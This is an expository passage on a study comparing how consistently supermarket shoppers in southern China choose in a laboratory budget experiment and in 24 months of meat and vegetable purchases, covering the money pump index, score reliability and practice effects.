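Laboratory results would be a better guide to markets if people who choose consistently in experiments also shopped consistently. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of consistency in 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using records of the meat and vegetables each had bought over 24 months. In the experiment, each shopper divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times. The accounts converted tokens into cash at different rates, and each had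 an even chance of determining the payment.

Chen and colleagues measured how closely each person's decisions fitted a single stable set of preferences. Suppose meat costs 20 yuan a kilo and vegetables 10 in one month, and a shopper buys 3 kilos of meat and 1 of vegetables for 70 yuan. The next month the prices are swapped, and she buys 1 kilo of meat and 3 of vegetables, again for 70 yuan. In each month she could have bought the other month's basket for 50 yuan, so each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought. A trader could in principle buy each basket at the lower prices and sell it to her at the higher ones, making 40 yuan of the 140 she spent. One of their measures, the money pump index, is based on this potential profit as a share of spending.

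The average person was close to fully consistent in both settings, scoring 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket on the researchers' main index, where 1 is perfect. But a person's score in one setting was essentially unrelated to her score in the other, and the same was true of the money pump index. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person's decisions were more consistent than random choices with the same budgets would be. By this standard, 77% of people approximately followed stable preferences in the experiment and 23% did in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket (22.5% against 23.1%).

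Part of the explanation may be that the supermarket scores are unreliable. Scores for 938 customers from two separate pairs of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. In a further experiment with 302 other customers, scores on the token task correlated at 0.41 with scores on a task about sharing money with a stranger. If we treat 0.15 and 0.41 as rough reliabilities for the two kinds of score, even a perfect link between laboratory and supermarket consistency would produce a correlation of only about √(0.15 × 0.41), or 0.25. With more than a thousand people, the study should have detected a correlation that large, so a strong link is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

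Some of the apparent inconsistency in the supermarket may also be harmless. The shoppers' tastes differed between spring and the colder seasons, between mealtimes and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price goods. Someone who wants more vegetables in spring than in winter may fail a test that assumes constant tastes, even if her choices are consistent within each season.

The type of practice shoppers had also seems to have mattered. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, by about 0.024 on the main index for every ten extra shopping days a month, but not significantly more consistent in the experiment. Within the experiment, the average score rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. Both results fit Plott's idea that experience helps, although frequent shoppers may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice. Neither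 result suggests that people develop a general habit of consistency that carries over between settings.

Chen and colleagues did not study preference reversals or take money from anyone through arbitrage, so their results do not rule out a lasting effect of Chu and Chu's trades. But those results make it unsafe to assume that a subject who has become coherent about roulette bets will shop more coherently. To test that, researchers would have to trade with a randomly chosen half of a large group of shoppers and compare the two halves' later purchases. The supermarket scores vary so much from one period to another that detecting a small effect would probably require a group much larger than a thousand.
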